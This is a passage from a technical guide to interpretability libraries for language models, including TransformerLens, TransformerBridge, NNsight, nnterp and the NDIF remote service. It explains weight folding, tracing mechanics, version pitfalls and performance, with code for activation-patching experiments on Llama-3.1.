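By default, `from_pretrained` also rewrites the weights into a form that gives the same next-token probabilities but is easier to analyse. The steps are simplest to follow for GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm as its normalisation:

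$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)} .$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, $\sigma(x)$ their standard deviation and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift each coordinate. Every matrix $W$ that reads the residual stream, with bias $b$, receives the output of a LayerNorm, so

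$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b) .$$

TransformerLens folds LayerNorm's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ into the linear layer that follows, replacing that layer's weights $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ and its bias $b$ with $W\beta + b$. The LayerNorm then computes only the normalized input $\hat{x}$. The division by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ cannot be folded because it is not linear.

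Centring relies on the subtraction of $\bar{x}$. Adding the same number to every coordinate of $x$ leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged, so the model ignores whatever its layers write in the direction of $\mathbf{1}$. TransformerLens removes this component from each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{out}} \rightarrow \left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right) W_{\text{out}},$$

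where $d$ is the width of the stream. It does the same to the output biases and the embeddings, and the stream then has a mean of zero at every layer. *Further Comments*, the library's notes on its settings, derives these steps and then adds: "Why is removing this dimension useful? I have no idea!"

The unembedding has a similar spare direction. A softmax turns logits into probabilities, and adding a constant $c$ to all of them makes no difference:

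$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

TransformerLens subtracts the mean unembedding vector from every token's unembedding vector, so that the logits at each position average zero. Finally, it moves the biases on each head's value vectors into the attention layer's output bias. It can do this because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a bias on its values adds the same vector to the layer's output wherever the head attends.

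Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean, and has no $\beta$. Adding a constant to every coordinate now changes the result, so centring the residual stream would change the model. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, folding for RMSNorm should leave out both the bias step and the centring of the reading weights. The two models therefore end up with different changes:

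| Step | Effect on GPT-2's activations | Effect on Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Folding the norm's weights | attention and MLP inputs become $\hat{x}$ | the same |
| Centring the writing weights | the residual stream loses its mean | does not apply |
| Centring the unembedding | all logits at a position shift equally | the same |
| Folding value biases | value vectors lose a constant | no biases to fold |

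The processing is most useful for direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. The final stream is a sum of vectors $c_k$, which for Llama-3.1-8B are the embedding and the outputs of 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs. If $u$ is the unembedding vector for " Paris" minus the one for " Rome", then after folding

$$D = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k u \cdot c_k ,$$

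where for Llama $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the final stream. Each component's share of the logit difference is one dot product. In an unprocessed GPT-2, the researcher would have to multiply $u$ by $\gamma$, subtract the mean from each $c_k$ and keep track of a separate term for $\beta$. Leaving out $\gamma$ is an easy mistake, and nothing in the output gives it away. Centring the unembedding helps with attributions to a single logit, because otherwise a component that raised every logit by 5 would seem to favour " Paris". For the difference between two logits it has no effect.

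The formula treats $\sigma$ as a constant, although removing a component would also change $\sigma$. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found a discrepancy between direct logit attribution and the true direct effect of heads in GPT-2 Small. The discrepancy disappeared in a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm. Attribution patching, however, was no more accurate in the retrained model, so its errors must come mainly from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax and the MLPs.

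Processed activations are not interchangeable with Hugging Face's. If a probe with weights $w$ was trained on GPT-2's residual stream in Hugging Face, its output on the centred stream changes by $\bar{x}$ times the sum of the coordinates of $w$, and $\bar{x}$ varies from token to token. For Llama, the residual stream stays the same apart from rounding, so the probe and the patching experiment would still work. Llama's MLP inputs do change, so a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer, would receive $\hat{x}$ instead of the $\gamma \odot \hat{x}$ it was trained on.

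Rounding adds a further difference, because the product of two 16-bit numbers usually doesn't fit into 16 bits. In bfloat16, the rounding error is up to 0.4% per weight. It's safer to fold the weights in 32 bits, or to skip the processing with `fold_ln=False` and `center_unembed=False` if the analysis doesn't need it.

### What the separate implementation costs

TransformerLens loads models slowly because it has to load the Hugging Face version first and then convert, process and copy its weights. During loading, memory temporarily holds two versions of the model. Each copy of Llama-3.1-8B takes 32 GB at the default 32-bit precision. Libraries that run the Hugging Face model directly avoid the second copy.

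TransformerLens was slow to support new models because someone had to reimplement each architecture's forward pass in the library and check it. Bryce Meyer, who took over as maintainer in 2024, reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that missing models were among the most common complaints he heard. He also suspected memory leaks, because the library seemed to keep unused tensors in memory in several places. When he later sought money on the funding site Manifund to build a replacement, version 2 supported about 200 models.

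Numerical mismatch is a worse problem than slowness because it is hard to notice. A reimplementation can run without errors and write fluent text but still compute a slightly different function from the original. This happened with Llama-3.1, which rotates its queries and keys by angles that grow with position at a rate set by the rotary base. Version 2.8.1 corrected the base for the Llama-3.1 series and added the rescaling of angles that these models use for long texts, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. Version 2.15.1 fixed the rotary code again.

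Errors of this kind grow with the distance between tokens, so the output for a short prompt such as "The Louvre is in" may look nearly right while the output for a long document is wrong. Published papers that studied Llama-3.1 in an earlier version of TransformerLens analysed only an approximation of the model, and readers can't tell how close it was without the version number.

Other differences come from settings. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading the modified GPT-2 into TransformerLens. The code has to disable the LayerNorms after loading because TransformerLens overwrites epsilon, a small constant in the normalisation formula that the modified model relied on.

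A researcher can check whether the two implementations match by running a few dozen prompts, some of them long, through both. The comparison should use log-probabilities, because centring the unembedding shifts the logits but leaves the log-probabilities unchanged. Both runs should also receive the same token IDs, to rule out an extra beginning-of-sequence token.

### Version 3.0 and TransformerBridge

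*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a reversal of the original design. The new system, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps its modules in standard components with hook points. For each architecture, contributors now write an adapter instead of a new forward pass. The adapter identifies the model's parts, for instance that `model.layers` holds Llama's blocks. Meyer designed TransformerBridge, and Jonah Larson, who became the primary maintainer in February 2026, finished it. At its release, version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

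To move the patching experiment to the bridge, a researcher changes the import, the loading call and, preferably, the hook's name:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
name = "blocks.16.hook_out"
```

The old name still works as an alias, but one alias needs care. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` both as the output of attention and as the residual stream after attention. The two differ by the block's input, so anyone who needs the stream between attention and the MLP should check that the cached tensor equals that input plus the attention output.

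Weight processing is now optional. The bridge loads the original weights by default, so its activations match Hugging Face's, and probes and sparse autoencoders trained on those activations work without conversion. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` applies HookedTransformer's weight processing. Old notebooks can go wrong because a GPT-2 script with only its loading line updated will still run and produce plausible attributions, but from unfolded weights.

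### How closely the bridge matches Hugging Face

Wrapping the original model removes most sources of mismatch, but not all. To provide hook points inside attention, the bridge recomputes attention in its own code for many architectures. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, this code paired the coordinates for rotation in Llama's way instead of ERNIE's, and the logits were off by as much as 13.6 until the maintainers fixed it. The change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* records this and several similar repairs. Another bug left the wrappers in training mode, so models with a nonzero dropout setting randomly dropped attention weights and gave different answers on each run.

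Compatibility mode can change a model's outputs. With a 6-billion-parameter model from Arcee, it raised the average loss from 2.34 to 10.87, about as bad as guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. The maintainers attributed this to the architecture's extra normalisation after each attention and MLP block, and they turned folding off for that architecture. A tiny version with random weights had passed every test. On Google's VaultGemma, compatibility mode shifted logits by 9.6 even with every weight-processing step disabled.

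The list of supported models has grown faster than anyone can test it. A search of Hugging Face's catalogue on 7 July 2026 brought the total to 15,585 models, of which the maintainers had verified 1,109. Claude co-wrote the update that recorded these figures and added adapters for dozens of architectures. The tests ran in 32 bits on a CPU, which limited them to models with at most about 10 billion parameters. For architectures that exist only in larger sizes, the maintainers tested tiny stand-ins, often with random weights. As the Arcee case shows, a stand-in can hide a serious fault, so researchers should make their own comparison before relying on a large model. `check_model_support` reports whether a given model has passed.

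### Multi-GPU and quantised loading since the launch

Version 3.0 dropped four loading options: `n_devices`, which spread a model over several GPUs, `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers` and `n_ctx`. Larson planned to work on multi-GPU and quantised loading over the following three months. The package tracker depscope lists version 3.1.0 on its *transformer-lens* page. The current loading function accepts `n_devices` and `n_ctx` again, along with Hugging Face's `device_map` and `max_memory`.

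Setting `n_devices=4` makes the bridge request a "balanced" placement from Hugging Face, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu module*. Each GPU then holds consecutive whole layers. Unlike in tensor parallelism, the GPUs mostly take turns on a single prompt, so the extra ones add memory but not speed. This arrangement suits hooks because each layer's activations are complete and on one GPU, where the cache leaves them by default.

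To use a quantised model, the researcher first loads it through Transformers with a bitsandbytes configuration, which stores the weights in 8 or 4 bits, and then passes it to the bridge as `hf_model`. The weight processing is designed for ordinary matrices, so a researcher who wants the old names on a packed 4-bit model should skip it by calling `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)`.

`first_n_layers` is still missing from the bridge, though reducing the number of layers through `hf_config_overrides` should have the same effect. `start_at_layer`, which lets HookedTransformer begin a pass partway through, raises an error in the bridge because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. In a sweep that patches the residual stream after each of Llama's 32 layers, there are on average 15.5 layers above the patch, so a HookedTransformer script that starts from the patched stream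 does roughly half as much computation as the bridge.

Neither Larson's announcement nor the migration guide gives speed or memory figures for the bridge. It should load faster and need less memory than HookedTransformer, since it doesn't convert the model into a second implementation. A forward pass probably takes about as long as one in Transformers with eager attention, plus some time for the hook points. For long answers, the eager Python code still takes the most time. `generate(return_cache=True)`, which handles one sequence at a time, adds another full pass over the finished text to collect the activations.

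HookedTransformer works in all 3.x releases, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* lists it as deprecated, with removal planned for the next major version. Larson is also considering removing the old hook names in that version. An existing project can stay on HookedTransformer by requiring `transformer_lens~=3.0`, which excludes version 4. Pinning an exact version is better for a published experiment, because fixes within a series can change a model's outputs.

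## NNsight: writing interventions as ordinary Python

NNsight replaces the small functions that hooks require with a block of ordinary code. Inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, a researcher reads and assigns activations as if they were variables. The library comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a Northeastern University project that also runs this code remotely on large shared models. NNsight wraps the Hugging Face model without rewriting it, so the activations and module names match those in Transformers. It also works with any other PyTorch model.

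Reading the residual stream after layer 16 takes two lines:

```python
with model.trace("The Louvre is in"):
    resid = model.model.layers[16].output.save()
```

Every module has an `.output`, an `.input` (its first positional argument) and an `.inputs`, which also includes keyword arguments, which an ordinary pre-hook misses. NNsight discards values when the block ends unless the user calls `.save()` on them. Forgetting to do so is the first pitfall listed in NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a long manual for coding agents that is just as useful to people.

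### The patching experiment in one pass

NDIF's *nnsight*, the package page for release 0.8.4 of November 2026, loads language models with `TransformersModel`. Older examples use `LanguageModel`. The whole experiment fits into a single forward pass over a batch of three rows, because the Colosseum prompt goes in once with the patch and once without it:

```python
import torch
from nnsight import TransformersModel

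model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B",
    dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda", dispatch=True)
tok = model.tokenizer
tok.padding_side = "left"
paris, rome = [tok.encode(w, add_special_tokens=False)[0]
               for w in (" Paris", " Rome")]
layer = model.model.layers[16]

def diff(logits):
    last = logits[0, -1].float()
    return last[paris] - last[rome]

with model.trace() as tracer:
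    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)

    with tracer.invoke("The Louvre is in"):
        louvre = layer.output[:, -1]
        barrier()
        d_louvre = diff(model.lm_head.output).save()

    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        barrier()
        layer.output[:, -1] = louvre
        d_patched = diff(model.lm_head.output).save()

    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        d_colosseum = diff(model.lm_head.output).save()

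score = (d_patched - d_colosseum) / (d_louvre - d_colosseum)
```

Each `invoke` adds a prompt to the batch, and the code under it works only on that prompt's rows, so `diff` can use row 0 every time. The barrier is necessary because the first two blocks both use layer 16. Without it, the second block refers to `louvre` before the first has made it available, and the script stops with a `NameError`. `louvre` needs no `.save()` because nothing outside the trace uses it.

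Left padding matters here because the prompts share a batch, whereas the earlier versions of the experiment ran one prompt at a time.

Anyone who finds the barrier confusing can save the Louvre vector in one trace and assign it in a second, though this takes another forward pass. Two traces also work well for a sweep over layers. The first saves the Louvre vector at all 32 layers, and the second runs the Colosseum prompt as a batch of 32 rows with a different layer patched in each.

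### From a recorded graph to a waiting thread

The code inside a trace has looked much the same since 2024, but NNsight now runs it differently. In the original design, NNsight gave the researcher's code stand-ins for the activations, and each operation on a stand-in added a node to what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. No computation ran until the trace block closed.

They define the graph in terms of the model's own computation, which has variable nodes $V$ (values) and apply nodes $A$ (operations, which in NNsight are PyTorch modules). The researcher's code has its own nodes $V'$ and $A'$, and two sets of edges join them to the model:

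$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A .$$

The getters $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and the setters $\mathcal{S}$ carry results back. In the patching experiment, one getter reads the Louvre vector and one setter writes it into the Colosseum run. The combined graph must have no cycles. A patch at layer 5, for example, can't depend on the output of layer 16 in the same run, because layer 16's output depends on layer 5's.

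Researchers can store this kind of graph as JSON, put it under version control or send it to another machine. NNsight could also catch many mistakes early by passing fake tensors, which have a shape and a type but no data, through the graph as it was built. But the stand-ins had no values while NNsight was recording the block. A Python `if` couldn't test one, so researchers had to use substitutes such as `nnsight.cond()` for conditions and `session.iter()` for loops.

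Version 0.5 did away with the substitutes by running the researcher's code directly. NDIF's *nnsight* outlines the mechanism on the page for release 0.6.2, and for the two-line example above it goes as follows:

1. NNsight finds the source code of the block, skips the block itself and compiles the code into a function.
2. The function starts in a worker thread. It stops at `layers[16].output`, because that value doesn't exist yet.
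3. The model's forward pass runs in the main thread. When layer 16 finishes, a PyTorch hook passes its output to the worker, and the model waits.
4. The worker continues with the real tensor until it needs another activation or reaches the end of the block. Then the model resumes.
5. After the forward pass, NNsight copies the saved values back into the script.

Only one thread runs at a time, so an edit can't interfere with the model's computation. NNsight installs each hook when the code first needs the value, and each hook runs once. Layers that the block doesn't access therefore run without hooks.

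Because the worker has real tensors, `print`, `breakpoint()` and `if` all work. The conditional refusal method from the survey by Blum and colleagues needs ten hooks and some shared state in plain PyTorch, but here it's a condition and a loop:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    h = model.model.layers[12].output[:, -1]
    if torch.cosine_similarity(h, direction).item() > 0.5:
        for i in range(15, 24):
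            model.model.layers[i].output[:] += refusal
    logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

Under the new design, NNsight has to find the block's source text, so a trace may fail in code passed to `python -c` or generated on the fly. Exceptions occur in compiled code in another thread, so NNsight rebuilds the traceback to point to the researcher's line. Setting `CONFIG.APP.DEBUG = True` shows the internal frames too.

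Real tensors also bring back the usual problems with shared memory. If a researcher saves a layer's output and then sets it to zero with `output[:] = 0`, the saved value will be zero too, because it is the same tensor. Calling `.clone()` before `.save()` fixes this.

### Why the order of reads matters

A forward pass goes through the layers once, so a block has to read them in the order in which the model runs them. This trace fails:

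```python
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    late = model.model.layers[16].output.save()
    early = model.model.layers[5].output.save()
```

By the time the worker reaches the second line, layer 5 has already run and its output may no longer exist, so NNsight raises an `OutOfOrderError` with a message that the value "was missed". The two reads don't conflict, and the intervention graph would have allowed them because it ruled out only cycles. The thread design is stricter because it runs the lines in order without first checking which values later lines need.

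The rule also applies within a layer. Attention runs before the MLP, and the layer's own output comes last, so code that reads `layers[16].output` and then `layers[16].mlp.output` fails. Swapping the lines usually fixes the error. When it doesn't, an `invoke` without a prompt opens another thread that has access to the whole batch and can start again from the first layer.

`model.generate("Hello", max_new_tokens=5)` opens the same kind of block around the generation of a whole answer, and `for step in tracer.iter[:5]` loops over its steps. The loop shows which steps an edit applies to. This avoids the mistake described in the section on hooks, where a patch meant for the prompt changes every generated token.

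`tracer.iter[:]` has no upper limit, so the worker is still waiting for another step when generation ends, and code after the loop never runs. NNsight gives only a warning, so the first visible symptom may be a `NameError` further down the script. A bounded range avoids the problem. If the length of the answer isn't known in advance, the later code can go into a separate `invoke` without a prompt.

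`tracer.stop()` ends the forward pass early, which saves time when a probe needs only layer 16. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* puts the speedup at "often 2-5x", but it depends on where the pass stops. Layers are numbered from 0, so 17 of Llama's 32 layers have run by the end of layer 16, and the speedup can't be much more than 1.9-fold. `tracer.cache()` collects the outputs of many modules at once. By default it keeps everything, so it's best to give it a list of modules. It has to be called before any edits in the block.

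### Reaching values inside a module

Up to this point, NNsight reaches the same places as PyTorch's module hooks. Its `.source` attribute goes further. When a script uses it, NNsight rewrites the module's `forward` method and adds an access point at every function or method call in it. Printing `.source` shows the code with a name beside each call:

```python
attn = model.model.layers[16].self_attn
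print(attn.source)

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    args, kwargs = attn.source.attention_interface_0.inputs
    queries = args[1].save()
```

In Transformers' Llama code, the function `attention_interface` computes attention. Its second argument contains the queries after the model has rotated them to encode position. Module hooks can't access these rotated queries, but NNsight's `.source` can, without any changes to Hugging Face's code.

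The same call returns the attention output first and the attention pattern second. One recipe in NDIF's guide mistakenly stores `output[0]` as `attn_weights`, though the guide's own printout of the code shows that the first item is the attention output. The pattern is `output[1]`, and it is available only if the model uses eager attention, since `.source` can't access operations inside a fused kernel.

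Changing the pattern at this point has no effect, as with a hook on `self_attn`. To edit the pattern, the researcher has to use a second `.source` on `attention_interface_0` and change the result of the softmax or of the dropout step that follows.

These names come from the text of Hugging Face's code. If a developer renames a function or adds a second call to it, `attention_interface_0` may disappear or refer to something else. A script that uses `.source` should therefore pin its version of Transformers. Printing the code again after an upgrade is a quick way to check the names.

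Code inside a trace can also call modules outside their normal order. For example, `model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h))` turns a residual vector from any layer into logits, a technique called the logit lens. A module called this way skips NNsight's hooks, so the extra call isn't confused with the model's own use of `lm_head`. A user who attaches a sparse autoencoder and wants to read its features later in the trace has to turn the hooks on with `model.sae(h, hook=True)`.

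### Gradients

Gradients have a block of their own inside the trace. This one computes the gradient that attribution patching needs at layer 16:

```python
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    h = layer.output
    h.requires_grad_(True)
    d = diff(model.lm_head.output)
    with d.backward():
        g = h.grad[:, -1].save()
```

Importing NNsight replaces PyTorch's `Tensor.backward` with a version that also works as a `with` block. Inside the block, NNsight applies the waiting-thread method to the backward pass, with hooks on tensors instead of modules. Code there can access only `.grad` from the model, so it must read any activations it needs before entering the block.

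A script must read gradients from the last layer to the first, because they flow from the logits back to the embeddings. To estimate the effect of a patch at every layer of a 32-layer model, a script can save each layer's output in a list during the forward pass, then go through the list backwards to collect the gradients. Mistakes in the order are hard to diagnose because the error message identifies a tensor by a long number, not by its layer's name. A second backward pass over the same activations needs `retain_graph=True` on the first, as in ordinary PyTorch.

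Freezing the weights first is worthwhile here too. NNsight can wrap a model that Transformers has already loaded, as long as the script also supplies the tokeniser, so the script can call `requires_grad_(False)` on the model before wrapping it.

For work that only reads activations, the trace can go inside a `with torch.no_grad():` block. If PyTorch is recording for a backward pass, a saved activation keeps that record in memory, along with the earlier activations in it. A long capture can then run out of GPU memory even though the script saves only one layer.

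### What tracing costs

According to NDIF's guide, written before version 0.8, each trace has a fixed overhead of about 0.3 milliseconds for finding and compiling the code and starting the thread. Each access to an activation adds between 0.03 and 0.2 milliseconds. In the guide's example, saving 12 layers in 12 separate traces takes about 6 milliseconds, while saving them all in one trace takes about 0.7.

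A plain forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B takes around 33 milliseconds in Hugging Face's timing, so the fixed overhead is about 1%. Reading all 32 layers would add between 1 and 6 milliseconds, which matters mainly in long generations.

Sharing variables between `invoke` blocks also takes a little time. In its release notes for version 0.5.13, NDIF suggests that most people turn it off with `CONFIG.APP.CROSS_INVOKER = False`. The patching script above would then fail, because its second block uses a variable from the first.

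Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the 2024 version with three other libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. They measured how long each library took to load a model and to run activation patching on one batch of 32 examples. The examples came from a dataset of sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk in the TransformerLens demo. All times are in seconds:

| Library | Loading GPT2-XL | Loading Gemma-7B | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
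|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

On Llama, patching took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with every library. This is expected because the GPU spends nearly all that time on the model's own arithmetic, which is the same with each library. Loading took roughly three to five times as long with TransformerLens, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute to converting the weights.

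They conclude that the four libraries are comparable and that researchers should choose by features and ease of use. They don't discuss the exception, GPT2-XL, which took 2.8 times as long to patch with TransformerLens as with the other libraries. A likely reason is that GPT2-XL has 48 layers but only 1.5 billion parameters. Each operation finishes quickly on the GPU, so launching the many small operations in TransformerLens's separate implementation adds noticeably to the total time. On the two larger models, the arithmetic takes long enough to hide the launch time.

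These timings are now mostly out of date, because NNsight no longer builds a graph and TransformerBridge skips the conversion that made loading slow. The timings also cover only single forward passes, and the steering test by Blum and colleagues showed that results differ for generation.

### The vLLM backend

NNsight can also run a trace inside vLLM. NDIF rebuilt this backend in December 2025, in version 0.5.13, and added support for tensor parallelism. The code looks much like any other trace, with vLLM's sampling settings as extra arguments:

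```python
import nnsight
from nnsight.modeling.vllm import VLLM

if __name__ == "__main__":
    model = VLLM("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B",
                 tensor_parallel_size=2, dispatch=True)
    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in",
                     temperature=0.0, max_tokens=5) as run:
        answer = nnsight.save([])
        for i in run.iter[:5]:
            answer.append(model.samples.output.item())
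```

vLLM runs the model in worker processes of its own, so the researcher's code has to travel to the model. *NNsight.md*, the technical manual that NDIF keeps alongside the source code, traces the route. The script's own process holds only an empty copy of the model, which has the module names but no weights. NNsight serialises the compiled block and attaches it to the request's sampling parameters, the object that normally holds settings such as the temperature. vLLM passes the parameters along with the prompt. In the worker process, a modified version of vLLM's model runner unpacks the code and runs it against the real model.

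Because vLLM keeps tokens in a flat table, the runner works out before each pass which rows belong to which request, and gives each block access only to its own request's rows. The numbering changes partway through a step, because the layers have one row per token while the logits and the sampled tokens have one row per request. The researcher's code can act during the forward pass, on the logits and on the sampled token. When a request finishes, the runner collects its saved values and removes its code from the batch.

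With tensor parallelism, each GPU has only its share of the attention heads and MLP units. If the researcher's code reads them, NNsight gathers the pieces so that every GPU has the full tensor, runs the code on every GPU, and splits the result again so that each GPU continues with its own part.

The researcher can therefore write the code as if there were only one GPU. Each such access requires a transfer between GPUs and enough memory on every GPU to hold the full tensor (56 MiB for the MLP units of a 2,048-token prompt). The code must also give the same result on every GPU, so a block that adds random noise should fix the seed. Otherwise, the GPUs may continue with pieces of different tensors.

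A trace written for Transformers doesn't always work unchanged in vLLM, because vLLM has its own implementation of each model. The Llama example in NDIF's release notes takes `[0]` from the output of `down_proj`, because vLLM's linear layers return a tuple where Hugging Face's return a tensor. A more awkward difference for the patching experiment is that vLLM's Llama layers return the residual stream in two parts, which the next layer adds together. A script has to add the two parts to read the stream, and change both to replace it.

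Like vLLM itself, the backend gives no gradients. It keeps vLLM's batching and memory management, but its Python hooks rule out CUDA graphs.

### nnterp: common names on top of NNsight

NNsight keeps Hugging Face's modules, so it shares two problems with plain hooks. Module names differ between model families, and some layers that used to return tuples now return tensors. Because of the second problem, NDIF's examples for release 0.6.2 use `output[0]` to get the residual stream from a GPT-2 layer, while those for 0.8.4 use `output`.

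Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a thin layer over NNsight that deals with both problems. Its `StandardizedTransformer` class gives the main modules the same names in every supported model, and it adds accessors that always return a plain tensor. Two lines of the patching script change:

```python
louvre = model.layers_output[16][:, -1]
# and, in the second block:
model.layers_output[16][:, -1] = louvre
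```

The same lines then work for Gemma, Qwen or GPT-2, as long as the model has a layer 16. The original module names still work, so a script can mix the two naming styles. If nnterp doesn't recognise a model, the researcher supplies a short configuration listing the names of the model's layers, attention and MLP modules.

nnterp also tests each model as it loads. It checks that module outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping layers behaves as it should. If the researcher has asked for attention patterns, it checks that the weights for each token add up to 1. These tests would catch a renamed module or a tuple that has become a tensor. When version 4.54 of Transformers made exactly that change for Llama and Qwen, they flagged it on the first day, according to Dumas, while many other experiments went wrong without an error. He is careful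 to call them sanity checks, since a model can pass them all and still have a subtler fault.

The nnterp paper gives the number of supported architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another, and lists 26 model classes that passed its tests. For four of these, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, access to attention patterns was unfinished. That feature depends on `.source`, so it requires eager attention and can break when Hugging Face changes its code. When the paper was written, nnterp had no common names for queries, keys, values or the units inside the MLP, so researchers had to use NNsight directly to access them.

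Dumas presents nnterp as a way to avoid choosing between TransformerLens and NNsight. TransformerLens offered consistent names but reimplemented every model, which risked numerical mismatch, while NNsight offered the exact model without consistent names. His criticism of TransformerLens applies to HookedTransformer. TransformerBridge, which came out five months later, shares nnterp's aim and also wraps Hugging Face's modules.

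TransformerBridge adds weight processing, the old TransformerLens names and hook points inside attention, at the risk of errors like the one with ERNIE 4.5. nnterp offers fewer access points but leaves the forward pass to Hugging Face. It is the safer choice for comparing the residual stream or the outputs of attention and MLP blocks across several model families. TransformerBridge saves more effort when working on individual attention heads or with notebooks written for TransformerLens.

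## NDIF: running experiments on a shared remote model

The tools covered so far need a machine that can hold the model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B fits on one GPU, but at 16-bit precision the weights take up 141 GB for the 70-billion-parameter version and 810 GB for the 405-billion-parameter version. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded on its own GPUs and lets researchers send experiments to them. The researcher's computer never holds the weights, and NDIF returns only the values marked with `.save()`.

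Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service after surveying 184 interpretability papers and noting the largest open model in each. In 2019 and 2020, the median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. They suspect that cost and engineering explain part of the gap, but the survey can't show this because small models are also easier to analyse and many researchers may have preferred them.

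A trace written for a local model needs few changes. The package page from NDIF adds an API key and the argument `remote=True`, so the patching script from the previous section could run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama like this:

```python
import os
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

CONFIG.set_default_api_key(os.environ["NDIF_KEY"])
name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B"
model = TransformersModel(name)
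layer = model.model.layers[40]

with model.trace(remote=True) as tracer:
    ...  # the same barrier and three invoke blocks as before
```

This model has 80 layers, so layer 40 is proportionally about as deep as layer 16 was in the smaller one. Without `dispatch=True`, NNsight builds a copy of the model but never loads the weights. The original script defines its helper function `diff` outside the trace, and copying that arithmetic into the blocks is safest. The run then returns three logit differences of a few bytes each, whereas saving the full logits for the three short prompts would return about 5 MB.

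### The route of a request

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the route in the 2024 version, which still recorded each experiment as an intervention graph:

1. NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF's web server.
2. The server puts the request in a queue. Ray, a system for distributing work across machines, passes it to the GPUs that hold the requested model.
3. A very large model is split into shards by tensor parallelism. The first shard receives the graph and forwards it to the others, and they all wait until every shard has a complete copy.
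4. The forward pass runs. If the experiment needs an activation that is spread over several GPUs, the shards gather it and split it again afterwards, as in NNsight's vLLM backend.
5. The first shard collects the saved values, places them in storage and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them and assigns them to the script's variables.

Since version 0.5, NNsight has run the researcher's Python directly, so a request now has to carry code instead of a graph.

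Every request has to wait in the queue and travel over the network, so sending fewer requests saves time. A session groups several traces into one request and keeps intermediate values on the server. Without a session, the Louvre vectors in the two-trace sweep over layers would travel to the researcher's computer and back.

### Sharing one model safely

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, NDIF ran a separate forward pass for each request, one after another. Users' prompts never shared a batch, so one user's patch couldn't be applied to another user's row, as can happen in an engine with continuous batching. NNsight applied each user's edits through hooks and removed them afterwards. Users who wanted to work with the weights got a copy. To use a model that needs a licence, such as Llama, a researcher must have permission on Hugging Face, because NNsight downloads the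 model's configuration from there.

The intervention graph also limited what a request could do, because it described operations on tensors instead of arbitrary code. Now that requests contain Python, the server needs some other restriction. NDIF's technical manual has a section on a whitelist of Python modules, so a trace that uses an unusual library may run locally but fail remotely.

Because requests run one at a time, each user's wait depends on the other users' requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 users of Llama-3.1-8B on a single 48 GB GPU. Each user sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens and saved the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and response times became more variable. These requests were tiny, and a long training job would delay the users behind it far more. The team planned to run several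 users' requests in the same forward pass, with each experiment confined to its own rows of the batch.

### Garçon and Petals

Garçon, an earlier internal Anthropic tool whose interface inspired TransformerLens, let researchers attach hooks to large models on a remote cluster. The hooks could contain any code, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider unsafe on a shared model, so each user needed a separate instance. Ten people studying a 70-billion-parameter model this way would need 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory for weights, against 141 GB for one shared copy. That much memory is easier to justify inside a company than in a free public service. With separate instances, though, users don't wait behind each other's jobs, and no whitelist is needed. According to *vllm lens*, the developers of vLLM-Lens, which runs very large models on a group's own cluster, are working on a Garçon-style interface.

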